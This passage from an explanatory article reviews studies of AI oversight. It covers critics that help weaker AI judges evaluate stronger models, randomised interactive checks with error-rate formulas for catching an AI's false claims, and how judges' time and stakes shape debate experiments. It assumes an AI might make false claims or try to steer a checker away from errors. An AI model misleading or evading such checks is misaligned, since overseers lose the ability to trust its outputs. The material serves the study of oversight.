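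That strategy works while people know things the AI doesn't, so it will catch fewer errors as AI knowledge grows. These experiments used models from 2023. Today's models are right more often, so accepting everything would score even better.

### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Developers who train AI systems need far more verdicts than people can give, so they often use other models as judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether adding a critic makes such judges more reliable. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic built on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then read the problem and the arguments and decided whether the solution was right. The models were free to choose which answers to defend, so the researchers compared this setup with open consultancy,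 in which a single model argues for the answer it chose.

The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those three, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false alarm rate stayed about the same. This is better than the trade of misses for false alarms in the COVID-19 calculation, but the result comes from problems whose answers a computer can check.

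In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairings also did less of their own checking. Without a critic, one of them tested the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised what the critic had written, like the second nurse who hears the first nurse's result and repeats it.

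Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a developer could get most of the gain from one critique without the expense of further rounds of argument. Because there were only five pairings, the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identify are plausible but not established. A critic that works well on code may also help less with an essay or a research plan.

### Questioning one AI with known error rates

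A person checking a chatbot's answer usually has no critic to help. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out mathematically when questioning a single AI can be enough. Their method counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, and that chance must hold whatever the AI replies. An explanation does not count as evidence, however convincing it sounds.

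Suppose an AI writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition that must hold for the claim to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks a condition at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the condition fails, the organiser rejects the schedule; otherwise, they keep picking conditions until they have enough evidence to accept it. The AI can't steer the organiser away from a conflict, because the conditions are picked at random.

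Let s be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and r the chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − r × s, so it passes n checks with a probability of at most

(1 − r × s)ⁿ

The person chooses n to bring this below the risk they will accept. But every extra check adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. If the AI always supplies what the person asks for, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least rⁿ.

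If each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the person will accept a 5% risk of being fooled, the formulas give:

| Chance of performing a check correctly (r) | Checks needed | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |

A person who makes a mistake in one check out of ten still gets good protection against false claims, but may reject almost half of the true ones. Breaking a review into small, easy checks makes the person more accurate on each check, but it can also increase the number of checks, and the person may become less accurate as they tire.

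Random checks are inefficient when each has little chance of finding the error. If the schedule breaks only one of its 20 requirements, an organiser who never makes mistakes would need 59 random draws to reduce the risk of missing it to below 5%. Checking all 20 once would be quicker and certain to find it.

The method requires someone to know s and r, which is realistic for schedules and some calculations but rarely for a diagnosis or a legal opinion. Zhang and colleagues used AI models for both roles in their simulations, so they did not measure how reliably people perform such checks. Their account does suggest a remedy for the freelancers' problem, which is that confirming a true detail in a wrong answer should add no confidence unless the check could have exposed the error.

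### Judges' time and stakes

The experiments limited judges' time in different ways, and Michael and colleagues did so by penalizing extra rounds. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. A judge who had put 80% on the right answer needed to reach about 83% to offset the penalty for another round. In a third of the mistakes judges made under debate, they had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to respond.

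Other studies limited the length of the arguments. Khan and colleagues allowed a total of 900 words, and Carro and colleagues told debaters to keep each turn within 100 words. A session on COVID-19 took about 11 minutes on average. People in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent about seven minutes on a question, and those in the second were to spend about 20 minutes on research. Accuracy was similar in the two experiments, but the tasks, participants and AI models differed. None of these studies randomly assigned human judges different amounts of time for the same debates, so they can't show how many errors a hurried judge would miss.

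These studies provide even less evidence about judges who must act on their verdicts. The judges of the story debates competed for places on a leaderboard, but their hourly pay didn't depend on their scores. Recchia and colleagues came closer to giving judges a stake by paying the second wave of freelancers $15 for each correct answer. Accuracy stayed at 74% among those without the research list and rose from 72% to 75% among those with it. But the researchers also changed the instructions about time and didn't assign the bonus at random.

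A bonus rewards accuracy whichever answer is right, but people who act on an answer often want a particular one. The tenant in the lease example has the best reason to read the landlord's email carefully, and also the best reason to hope that "an indoor cat" can cover a dog. None of these experiments compared judges in the tenant's position with judges who would not have to act on their verdict.
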